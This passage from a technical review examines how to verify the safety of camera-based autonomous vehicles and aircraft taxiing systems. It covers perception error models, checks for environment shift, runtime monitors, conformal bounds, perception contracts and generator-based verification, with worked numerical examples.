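The team then ran 500 simulations for each of three sensor sets in each of three situations. With the camera alone, the car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, and within a metre of a vehicle it was following in 61.6%. This never happened with the laser scanner or with all the sensors together. These results do not isolate the effect of long gaps. In the pedestrian test, the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position errors kept the car from recognising the coming collision.

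Piazzoni and colleagues' model creates errors only for objects that exist, so it produces no false alarms. They left weather to future work. They sampled simulated runs instead of computing over all possible ones, so their results are estimates for the situations tested and provide no bound for others.

### Designing a controller for intermittent detection

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a persistent error model to design the controller for a car that keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The car's perception system switches at random between normal operation and misdetection. The model is in continuous time, with a rate for each switch instead of a probability per frame.

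Misdetection ends at a rate of 4 per second, so it lasts a quarter of a second on average. In the easier tests, it begins at a rate of 0.5 per second, and the car lacks a proper distance measurement 0.5/4.5 = 11% of the time. In the hardest test, it begins at a rate of 3 per second, which raises the share to 3/7 = 43%.

The team derives a condition under which the average squared error in distance and speed stays bounded, and uses it to choose the controller's settings. In the hardest test, where the vehicle ahead also kept changing speed, the new controller held its distance. Three standard controllers failed to, and there were collisions at around four and seven seconds.

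The comparison shows the effect of more frequent gaps but not of longer ones, because the average gap was a quarter of a second throughout. The new controller has separate settings for misdetections, so misdetections must be identified as they happen, and in the model it still receives a noisy measurement of relative speed during them. A bound on the average error is a weaker guarantee than a low probability of collision, since rare large errors can occur even when the average is small.

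### Conditions missing from the list

Yan and colleagues assume that the switching rates are known, but note that real rates may vary with weather, traffic and light. A controller designed for quarter-second gaps has no guarantee in fog that hides the vehicle ahead for ten seconds.

The scenario method also covers only the conditions in its image data. Its bound holds for bright and dark periods in any order, but without images of wet tarmac there is no summary (A, b) for that condition. Light can change gradually too, and dusk may produce errors that are uncommon in both the bright and the dark images. Watson and colleagues plan to extend the method to continuous changes.

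An analyst can add conditions to the list, but each one needs its own images. In the bright group, TaxiNet correctly classified the position in 262 images of an aircraft at the centre and pointing right, but classified the aircraft as "pointing left" in one of them. Even if those images are independent, the 95% interval for the probability of this error is 0.0001 to 0.021. Dividing Boeing's 11,108 images by light, rain and type of surface, with two categories each, would leave an average of about 1,400 for each of the eight error models. For a condition that is not on the list, the analyst needs new images and a statistical test of whether the existing error model still fits.

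## Checking the error model in a new environment

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways in which operation can differ from the test data. A new controller may take the vehicle to some states more often. The error model still holds in that case if the bins are fine enough, because each row gives the error rates for a single true state. Different lighting, weather or airports can change the error rates themselves, so a failure probability computed from the old rates may no longer apply.

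Peper and colleagues propose a check for the second kind of change. They build an interval MDP from data collected in one environment and compute a lower bound on safety. Before the vehicle is used in a new environment, they collect labelled estimates there and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals, in which case the old bound still holds.

The team asked this question instead of running an ordinary significance test, which would only detect whether the two environments differ. With enough images, such a test would flag even a harmless difference. The intervals allow for some change because the model checker has already considered the worst error rates within them.

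### A Dirichlet distribution over error rates

The method describes what the new data say about a state's error rates with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. For a state with K possible estimates, each draw is a list p₁, …, p_K of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The distribution has a positive parameter a_i for each estimate, and its density is proportional to

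p₁^(a₁−1) · p₂^(a₂−1) · … · p_K^(a_K−1)

The average of p_i is a_i divided by the sum of all the parameters. The larger the parameters, the more closely the draws cluster around these averages.

Peper and colleagues start with a prior in which every parameter equals 1, which makes all lists equally likely. If the network then gives estimate i in n_i of the new images from that state, the parameter for estimate i becomes 1 + n_i. The state's score is the share of the updated distribution, the posterior, that lies inside all of the old intervals at once. The team estimates this share by drawing many random lists from the posterior and calculating the fraction that fit.

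In this example with invented numbers, a state has three possible estimates: correct, too far left and too far right. The old intervals for their probabilities are 0.65 to 0.90, 0.05 to 0.30, and 0 to 0.15. Ten new images give 8 correct estimates, 2 too far left and none too far right. The parameters become 9, 3 and 1, so the average probabilities are 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. All three averages lie inside their intervals, but the score is only 0.55 because ten images leave many other error rates plausible.

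| New images | Correct | Too far left | Too far right | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.02 |

A low score can therefore mean either that the environment has changed or that there are too few new images to tell.

The prior matters more when there are many possible estimates. In an illustration from the mountain-car study, one state has 11 possible estimates and 28 new images, with counts of 3, 7, 11 and 7 for four of the estimates and zero for the other seven. The posterior mean of those seven estimates' combined probability is still 7/39, or 18%. If they were also absent from 100 old images, each would have an interval from 0 to 0.059, and the probability that all seven rates lie inside their intervals would be only 0.46. The state's score could not exceed 0.46, however well the other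 four estimates matched.

### The guarantee for the new environment

Let V be the posterior probability that every error rate in the new environment lies inside its old interval, and let S be the old lower bound on the probability of success. Then, with probability at least V, the system's probability of success in the new environment is at least S.

V is a probability about the new environment, given the data and the prior, so it can be multiplied by S, unlike the confidence level of a Clopper-Pearson interval. If V is 0.9 and S is 0.8, the overall probability of success is at least 0.72. The published theorem is confusing because its outer probability is written as a probability over datasets and its conclusion refers to the old system. The definition and proof make clear that the claim concerns a belief about the new system.

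### Waypoint-following with a shifted sensor

The first test uses the synthetic waypoint system, which has no camera. The agent knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The team divided the area into 576 bins and collected 200 estimates in each.

The new environments were created by adding a constant offset to the estimates, and 1,000 runs were recorded in each. The system's score is the median of its states' scores.

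| Offset | Successful runs | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (four datasets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0.0000 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0.0000 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0.0000 |

Seven other shifted environments, with offsets between 2.47 and 2.90, also scored zero. Any threshold between 0 and 0.65 would separate the two groups perfectly.

The team's choice of shifted environments made this an easy test. They counted an environment as shifted only if the 99% confidence interval for its success rate lay entirely outside the model checker's computed range of 0.58 to 1.00, so the old guarantee had already clearly failed in every shifted environment. The team left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because this rule could not label them. The experiment therefore gives no information about these smaller shifts, where an analyst would most need a check.

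Simpler checks would have separated the same two groups. The average error of the estimates rose from zero to at least 2.45 units, and the 1,000 runs showed the fall in success directly.

### The camera-based mountain car

In the mountain-car study, a network estimates the car's position from a grey image, and a learned controller uses this estimate and the car's true speed to drive up the hill. The model has 1,008 bins and about 23,000 transitions, and the car must reach position 0.45 within 200 steps.

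The team reports successful verification "at states such as" position 0.2 with speed 0.07 and position 0.3 with speed 0.06, with a lower bound on success of 0.9991 for both. However, 0.07 is the car's top speed, and both positions are close to the goal. At each step in the standard version of this benchmark, the throttle changes the speed by 0.001 in either direction and the slope changes it by −0.0025 cos(3x), where x is the position. Even if the controller pushes the car backwards at every step, the car reaches the goal at 0.45 in four steps from the first state and three from the second. The result for these two states therefore provides almost no information about the vision network.

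The study did not test the error model in a changed environment. The 50 validation runs used the same image noise as the original data, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The study also showed single images with more noise. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the position error for one image was 0.58, outside the range of −0.5 to 0.5 that the model's error bins cover, so a validation test at that noise level would have been informative.

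### Wider intervals fit more environments but prove less

Widening the probability intervals in an interval MDP makes it more likely to fit a new environment but weakens the safety guarantee. If every interval ran from 0 to 1, the model would score 1 in every environment but give no useful safety bound. Intervals of zero width would give the strongest bound, but no new environment would fit them. The analyst has to choose a width in between, for example by changing the confidence level of the old intervals. In both studies, a higher level raised the score for new data but lowered the guaranteed probability of success.

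Bin size affects the balance too. The team varied it for the waypoint system at a fixed confidence level:

| Bin width | Lower bound on success | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

Peper and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which smaller bins raise the safety bound but lower the score. However, the score rises again in the last row. The bound of 0.9998 also exceeds all ten bounds in their main results for the same bin width, which range from 0.69 to 0.84. The comparison probably used a different starting point or noise level, so the trend is more informative than the individual values.

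### From one state to the whole system

The guarantee requires all the error rates in all the states to lie inside their intervals at once, but the experiments report the median state. These can be very different. The method updates each state separately, so the posteriors are independent and the joint probability is the product of the scores. If all 576 states in the waypoint system scored 0.99, the median would be 0.99 and the joint probability would be

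0.99⁵⁷⁶ ≈ 0.003

If every state scored 0.7, about the level in the unshifted environments, the joint probability would be around 10⁻⁸⁹. For a joint probability of 0.95, each state would have to score about 0.9999.

Peper and colleagues considered using the lowest score instead but rejected it because some bins contain only a few new data points and score poorly even when most of the state space matches well. The median is robust to such outliers, and it separated the two groups in their test. It is reasonable for detecting a large change that affects most states, but it can be 0.7 even if 287 of the 576 states score zero. A vehicle can fail because of a few states, and a patch of glare just before a crossing would hardly move the median.

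The team presents the theorem as a guarantee for its most conservative method, which uses the lowest score. That score is also too high to serve as V. In the example with 576 states at 0.99, the lowest score is also 0.99.

The published scores are therefore useful as a warning, but they are not the probability in the theorem, so a median of 0.70 does not mean the old safety bound applies with 70% probability.

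The team suggests concentrating validation on the states that carry the most probability in the safety calculation. An analyst could also skip the intervals and instead repeatedly draw a complete set of error rates from the posteriors, computing the failure probability for each set. The results would show directly how likely the new system is to meet its safety requirement, although the prior would still matter in states with few images.

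### A changed system may still be safe

If the new error rates fall outside the old intervals, the old proof no longer covers the system, but the system has not necessarily become dangerous. Suppose a detector missed 10 of 100 obstacles in the original environment, which gives a 95% interval of 0.049 to 0.176 for its miss rate. If it misses only 1% in the new environment, it has become safer, but its score will be close to zero once there are enough new images.

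Some changes for the worse are also harmless, because the commands stay the same or because the old bound was very cautious. In the waypoint study, the sensor could get much worse before the success rate fell from 1.00 to the guaranteed 0.58. Some of the smaller offsets the team left out may have been harmless too.

After a low score, the natural next step is to build a new interval MDP from the new data, which are already labelled. The intervals will be wide if there are few images, but the resulting bound will apply to the new environment.

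### Monitoring during operation

All of this requires data labelled with the vehicle's true state. A vehicle in operation usually does not know its true state and relies on the vision network to estimate it.

Many run-time monitors detect suspicious images instead. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check the operating conditions, monitors that detect images unlike the training data, and monitors that try to predict when the network will be wrong. It cites earlier work showing that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, because a network may handle a strange image well and fail on an ordinary one. The taxiing system's guard, which tries to predict errors, rejected 17.9% of the test images. A much higher rejection rate in operation would suggest that conditions had changed,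 but it would not show which error rates had changed or by how much.

Another group of monitors tests the probabilistic model itself. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) compare the model's prediction for each step with the state that follows. They keep a running average of how good the predictions are, with an interval that is valid at all times with high probability. Their method assumes the monitor can observe the system's state.

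### Betting against an interval model

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed method for interval models. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each next state. It makes only bets that would not increase its wealth on average under any probabilities the intervals allow. If it raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, the chance of an alarm when the model is right is at most 5%, however long the run lasts.

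In their example, an agent moves along a row of cells. According to the model, a move to the right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. The monitor multiplies its wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip. Even at the most favourable probability that the model allows, the expected multiplier is

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

so the bet is fair. Suppose that an unmodelled wind raises the true success probability to 0.95. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

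0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045

per step, and reaches ln 20 after about 67 steps.

In practice, the change in the environment is unknown, so the monitor has to learn which bets win. Kurečka and colleagues compared several monitor designs on an agent that usually moves left. A monitor given the true probabilities needed about 130 steps on average. One that learned about each transition separately needed about 2,100, because it had to learn the effect of the same wind again in every cell. Their own design, which used the cells' coordinates to combine evidence from different places, needed about 350.

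Across a larger set of 925 test cases, Kurečka and colleagues' general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of the mismatched runs that a monitor with the true probabilities detected. A monitor based on prediction scores missed 15.8%, and one that learned each transition separately missed 21.5%. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) also uses the approach of learning each transition separately, to test whether a sequence of states could have come from a given Markov chain.

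Even 130 steps can be too long, because an aircraft in the unguarded taxiing model has about a 2.3% chance of failing at each step, and around 95% of aircraft would fail by then. For such a system, the monitor would have to combine evidence from several runs or several aircraft.

### When only the estimates are visible

Kurečka and colleagues' theory also covers systems whose true state is hidden. For these systems, the monitor tests whether the sequence of estimates fits the model, which is a weaker check. Suppose TaxiNet starts to estimate the aircraft's position as one bin too far left. The controller steers right until the estimates are "centre", and the aircraft then travels one bin to the right of the line. After the first few steps, the estimates look much like those for an aircraft on the line. A monitor that receives only estimates and commands may have little evidence of the error,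 although the aircraft has lost 3.2 of its 8 metres of margin. The offsets in the waypoint test were also constant errors of this kind, but the check detected them because its data were labelled.

Scarbro and Mangal's run-time filter handles hidden states by tracking every belief about the true state that is consistent with the estimates, the commands and the error intervals. In a two-state example, the vehicle is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. It then receives an estimate that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 if the vehicle is in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 is now between 0.54 and 0.87. The filter allows an action only if it is safe with high enough probability under every belief in that range.

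In simulated taxiing over 20 steps, 25.5% of runs with this filter failed, and another 21.5% stopped because the filter blocked every action. With a version that used single error rates instead of intervals, 35.5% of runs failed and 15.5% were blocked. The filter does not check whether the intervals are still valid.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) estimates risk in a similar way, for example when an aircraft is landing near ground traffic. The monitor computes the highest risk that any model within the learned intervals would give for the observations so far. This estimate is guaranteed to be cautious only if the real system is one of those models.

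### A few labels, or a second source of information

A small number of true labels can reveal errors that the estimates alone would not. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few labelled inputs with many unlabelled ones, which a second model labels artificially. Suppose the vision network is wrong in 8% of 10,000 images according to the artificial labels. On 100 images with true labels, it is wrong in 12%, but the artificial labels would have given 7%. The corrected estimate is 8% + (12% − 7%) = 13%.

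The method raises an alarm when the average error rate since deployment exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. It limits the probability of a false alarm without assuming the artificial labels are accurate, but it assumes that the images in each batch are independent, which neighbouring video frames are not. It also tracks an overall error rate, so it could miss a change confined to a few critical states unless the analyst gave those errors more weight.

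*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes an alarm that needs no true labels after deployment. Zhang and colleagues write that the guarantees of such methods depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to validate.

Known geometry can sometimes replace labels. For aircraft landing, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates several points on the runway in each image. A consistency check measures how well these points fit together and doesn't require the aircraft's true position. The paper tests the check on artificial errors that place the far end of the runway 184 metres in front of its true location. Such a check can detect one point that disagrees with the others, but it may miss an error that moves all of them consistently.

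## Error bounds, contracts and image generators as alternatives

A stochastic error model needs a probability for each wrong estimate, and a change of weather or airport can make those probabilities inaccurate. Several alternatives don't need them. Conformal prediction bounds the size of the error. A perception contract specifies which estimates the controller can tolerate. An image generator or a geometric model replaces only the camera and keeps the network in the analysis.

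### A bound from 99 errors

Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data to compute a bound that a new error will stay within with a chosen probability. Suppose an analyst measures the network's position error on 99 labelled images and wants a 95% bound. With N errors sorted from smallest to largest and an error level ε, the bound is the error in place

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95. If the five largest errors are 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.0 metres, the 95th error is 0.9 metres, and that is the bound.

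This works for any distribution of errors and assumes only that the 100 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and in 95 of those places it is no larger than 0.9 metres.

The same data give a 99% bound of 3.0 metres, the largest error. They cannot give a 99.5% bound, because the formula would set it to the 100th smallest error and there are only 99 images.

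The 95% coverage is an average over both possible datasets and new images. With a dataset of 99 errors, the bound has about a 1 in 40 chance of covering fewer than 90% of new errors. The guarantee from an interval MDP treats uncertainty about the dataset separately from uncertainty about new images.

Neighbouring images in a run are not exchangeable with images from other runs. The analyst can avoid this problem by recording only the largest error in each of 99 complete runs. The same calculation then gives a bound that holds throughout a new run with 95% probability. This works however errors persist or cluster within a run, because each run contributes only one number.

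### Bounds that vary with the state

A single bound for the whole run has to cover the places where the network does worst, even if the vehicle spends little time there. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, therefore compute a separate bound for each region of the state space:

1. Divide the states into M regions.
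2. For each recorded run and each region, take the largest error that occurred while the vehicle was in that region.
3. Compute a conformal bound for each region at error level ε/M.

By the union bound, all the regional bounds hold throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − ε. The team then uses reachability analysis to compute, for each step, a set containing every state the vehicle could be in if each error stays within the bound for the current region. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle's failure probability is at most ε.

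The team tested this on the camera-based mountain car. They used 500 runs to choose the regions with a genetic algorithm, which gives extra weight to states that the car visits often or early, since an early error widens all later sets. They used another 1,500 runs to compute the bounds. With seven regions and ε = 0.05, if every run visits a region, its bound is the 1,491st smallest of 1,500 errors, so at most nine runs can exceed it.

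In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) extended the method to two-dimensional regions and let each region have its own error level. The reachability analysis branches when a set overlaps several regions or several possible commands, so they also merged similar branches. Their second case was an F1Tenth race car taking a corner with a laser scanner. Both studies compared the method with existing conformal bounds that vary with time instead of state.

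| Case | Measure | Bounds vary with time | Bounds vary with state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain car, first study | Widest set at any step | 0.225 | 0.115 |
| Mountain car, extension | Widest set at any step | 0.177 | 0.115 |
| Racing car | Total area of the sets | 2.469 m² | 2.456 m² |
| Racing car | Verified distance from the wall | 20.0 cm | 21.1 cm |

A single bound for all states gave a set 0.939 units wide on the mountain car's track, which is 1.8 units long. The gain over the time-based method shrank in the extension because the team gave that method more runs for tuning. The gain nearly disappeared on the racing car. The smaller sets for the mountain car took 256 hours of computing, compared with 48. Letting the error levels differ between regions barely changed the best mountain-car result.

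The mountain-car network had been trained on images that varied only in contrast, and Waite and colleagues present its runs on blurred images as a test of unfamiliar conditions. The runs used to derive the bounds had the same blur, so the guarantee does not extend to kinds of noise missing from those runs.

Both studies also require the recorded runs to use the same controller and the same distribution of starting states as the runs being predicted. Each of the 1,500 runs is therefore a test of the complete system. If none had failed, the Clopper-Pearson interval would put the failure probability below 0.25%, a much stronger result than the 5% from reachability analysis. The reachable sets also show where the vehicle can go, which Waite and colleagues suggest using for monitoring and for planning around other vehicles. They plan to extend the method to data from a different controller, where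 a direct count of failures would no longer apply.

### The same errors as a distribution and as a bound

An invented example shows when a bound is tighter than a stochastic model. An aircraft starts within 0.2 metres of the centre line and fails if it gets more than 1.4 metres away. At each step it moves half the estimated distance back towards the line. If y is its true position, measured to the right, and r is the error in the estimate, its next position is

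y′ = y − (y + r)/2 = (y − r)/2

In 99% of images, the network's position error is at most 0.2 metres. In the other 1%, the network estimates that the aircraft is 2 metres to the right of its true position. One such error moves the aircraft about a metre to the left, which is still safe. Two in a row move it at least 1.45 metres from the line, which is outside the safe limit. If an accurate estimate comes between the two errors, the aircraft stays within the limit.

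The table gives results for a run of 20 images, assuming unlimited data. In the first case, large errors occur independently. In the second, 1% of runs have a large error in every image and the rest have none.

| Large errors | True failure probability | Markov chain | Best conformal limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.18 |
| Throughout 1% of runs | 0.01 | 0.0019 | 0.01 |

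When errors are independent, the Markov chain gives the right answer and the conformal limit is almost 100 times too high. About 18% of runs contain at least one large error, so a 95% bound must be 2 metres. Reachability analysis with that bound allows two large errors in a row and cannot prove the aircraft safe. The bound falls to 0.2 metres only if the analyst accepts an error level of 18%, and the analyst can then show that the failure probability is at most 18%.

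In the second case, the chain's result is too low by a factor of five because the error rate per image has not changed. The conformal limit is exact because 99% of runs contain only small errors and every run with large errors fails.

An error bound also works well when all errors are small, because it preserves their size in metres, which a confusion matrix with wide bins loses.

### Perception contracts

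A conformal bound takes its size from the data, and the analyst then checks whether the vehicle is safe within it. A perception contract starts from the safety requirement. For each true state s, it gives a set M(s) of permitted estimates. With R for a set of safe states that the vehicle should never leave, a contract has to meet two conditions:

- **Correctness:** from any state in R, every permitted estimate leads to a next state that is also in R.
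- **Conformance:** the network's estimate is always in M(s), in every environment condition that the contract covers.

If correctness and conformance both hold, a vehicle that starts in R stays there indefinitely. Ordinary verification tools can prove correctness because it concerns only the controller and the dynamics, but analysts can usually only test conformance, which concerns the network and the camera.

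The idea goes back to *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022), which divides the states into cells and uses linear regression to find the centre of the network's estimates in each cell. This captures systematic errors, such as a tendency to place the car too far left. An optimisation program then finds the largest circle around that centre in which no estimate can make the controller break the safety requirement. The size of the circle does not depend on the spread of the network's actual errors.

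The team then measures what they call precision, the share of the network's estimates that fall inside the circle. They test at least 300 simulated images per cell, so Hoeffding's inequality gives 90% confidence that a cell's true precision is at most 0.062 below the measured value.

The two cases were a car that keeps to its lane using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. With the finest grid, precision for the car exceeded 90% in several cells but was close to zero near the centre of the lane, where the car is safest. The car was required never to increase its error, a single number combining distance and heading errors. A car that is almost perfectly centred can meet this requirement only with an almost perfect estimate. When the team required only that the combined error stay below a fixed limit, the problem at the centre disappeared.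 Low precision can therefore result from an overly strict requirement as well as from a poor network.

### Why a broken contract gives no failure probability

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as the probability that the system is safe. They sampled states and conditions uniformly, but a real car visits some states far more often than others. Small shortfalls in precision also compound over a run. The car takes ten images a second, or 30 in a three-second run. If each estimate has an independent 90% chance of being permitted, about 4% of runs stay within the contract throughout.

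The other 96% of runs need not end in failure. The proof covers a vehicle only while its estimates are permitted and provides no information about what happens after the first one that is not. In the aircraft example, a contract can permit errors of up to 1.4 metres, because (1.4 + 1.4)/2 = 1.4. The 2-metre errors break this contract in 1% of images, which is consistent with very different risks:

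| Errors that break the contract | Share of images | Failure probability over 20 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 metres, independent | 1% | Below 0.00002 |
| 2 metres, independent | 1% | 0.0019 |
| 2 metres, throughout 1% of runs | 1% | 0.01 |

In the first row, the aircraft leaves the safe area only after at least three large errors in a row.

An analyst can still get an upper limit on the failure probability by measuring the share of complete runs that break the contract at least once, since a run that never breaks it cannot fail. This gives the same kind of result as a conformal bound and has the same weakness, because it counts a run as a failure even if its only violation was harmless.

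### Correcting estimates to meet a contract

A contract cannot be checked directly during operation because the true state is unknown. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the contract in reverse to find all the true states that could have produced a given estimate. The controller then acts as if the vehicle were in the riskiest of those states, such as the one closest to the car ahead.

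They prove that this keeps the vehicle safe under two main conditions. The set must always contain the true state, and any command that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. Neither condition is proven for the tested system, because the team trained a neural network to produce the sets from about 5,000 pairs of states and estimates, and chose the weights in their risk measure by trial and error.

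The test simulated a car following another vehicle along a lane, in 54 scenarios that combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 with the true state, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used the vision networks. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 (73%) safe as well. Completion times rose by an average of 2.8%, so the car was not staying safe simply by stopping.

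Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state was outside the computed set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If the misses were spread evenly, almost every run of 100 images would contain at least one, including the runs that ended safely, so the proof probably does not explain all 33 successes.

The outcome also depended strongly on the controller. The correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios for one controller, 12 for another and only 6 for the third, although all three used the same vision networks and the same method for computing the sets. No one could have predicted these differences from the 91.2% figure alone.

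### Replacing the camera with an image generator

The methods above treat the camera and the network as one black box. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replace only the camera, using a generative adversarial network (GAN) they trained on 10,000 simulated runway images. The GAN's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for differences between images taken from the same state. Its output feeds into the real vision network. The combined network takes four numbers instead of an image, few enough for a neural network verifier to handle.

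The team divided the states into 16,384 cells and found the smallest and largest steering commands possible in each one. They then computed which cells the aircraft could reach. If the initial heading error is reasonably small, the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centre line from nearly any starting point on the runway. If it starts within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it settles near the line within 16 seconds.

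This result covers every image the generator can produce, in any order, so persistent errors need no special treatment. It doesn't include a probability. In the aircraft example, if two images in the generator's range could cause 2-metre errors, the verifier would find a path to failure and could not certify the aircraft, even if those images were rare. If such images occurred in flight but the generator could not produce them, the verifier would certify an aircraft that sometimes fails.

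The guarantee therefore depends on whether the generator's range includes the images a real camera would take. Katz and colleagues check this by finding the generated image closest to each training image and measuring the pixel difference. Two images with similar pixels can still lead the vision network to different estimates. Verifying a small neighbourhood of pixel disturbances around every generated image would solve this problem if every real image fell inside one of these neighbourhoods, and the team lists this as future work.

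The training images also came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day for future work. They removed the outer part of the generator's range because it often produced distorted images. This barely changed the measured match to the training images, but the proof no longer covers the removed part.

Verification also limits which vision network an analyst can use. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that Katz and colleagues reduced the colour images to 8-by-16-pixel greyscale. Their analysis includes a real network, but it takes 128 input values instead of 216,000.

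### Better generators and harder networks

The extra inputs to a GAN have no clear physical meaning. Akinwande and colleagues address this weakness with a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. A proof using this generator covers a known set of conditions, to the extent that the generated images are accurate.

Akinwande and colleagues tested verification on emergency braking, with 10,000 cells of starting distances and speeds. On the grey version, where *Scalable Surrogate Verification* had left 3,868 cells undecided, they decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding an unsafe run from each of the other 3,464. However, this result uses the older GAN, which scored only 0.449 out of 1 for structural similarity to real simulator images. Their own generator scored 0.713 on grey images and 0.823 on colour ones. With the colour generator,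 they decided 8,175 of the 10,000 cells.

The colour result also required a simpler vision network, which estimates distance with an average error of 0.384 metres, compared with 0.166 for the benchmark's original network. In about ten hours of computing, the team could verify 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with the original, so an analyst who needs a proof may have to use a less accurate network.

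### Building the camera from geometry

A geometric model calculates each image from a description of the scene, without a learned generator. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues represent the scene as coloured triangles and the camera as a pinhole that projects them onto a grid of pixels. Because pixels have a finite size, the camera can move slightly without changing the image. All positions with the same image form an image-invariant region, and the vision network gives the same command throughout it. A verification program can therefore check the infinitely many positions in a region at once.

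The team used this method to verify a simulated road-following drone. The basic version worked for scenes with around 100 triangles, and a version that groups regions handled more complex scenes. The drone is modeled as a single point, its camera always faces the same way, and it must move forward by a minimum amount at each step.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates bounds on each pixel by moving the objects in a scene separately and recombining them. It tests this method on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), geometric bounds work well in structured settings such as runway landing and lane keeping but struggle in unstructured ones.

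An analyst who uses a geometric model has to trust its description of the scene. For example, a taxiway model that omitted the aircraft's own shadow would have missed the early TaxiNet's afternoon failures. Habeeb and colleagues cite earlier tests in which 93.3% of safe simulated runs were also safe on a real track, and 62.5% of unsafe simulated runs were also unsafe there. Even a perfect proof about the simulated scene would not rule out failures like those seen on the track for the other 6.7% of safe simulated runs.

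### Comparing the guarantees

| Stand-in | What has to be true | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stochastic error model | Error probabilities are right and depend only on the modelled state and condition | A failure probability, or bounds on it |
| Conformal bound | New runs come from the same source as the recorded ones | Failure probability at most ε, if the reachable sets are safe |
| Perception contract | Every estimate is in the permitted set | No failure from any state in R |
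| Image generator | The generator can produce every image the camera will take | No failure from the verified starting states |
| Geometric camera model | The scene and camera descriptions are accurate | No failure from the verified starting states |

For very small failure probabilities, the choice is mainly between a stochastic model and one of the last three methods. A conformal bound with one region needs at least 999 recorded runs to show that the failure probability is at most one in 1,000, and one with seven regions needs at least 6,999. A stochastic model can give much smaller figures from less data because it multiplies probabilities, but those figures are only as reliable as its assumption that errors at different steps are independent.
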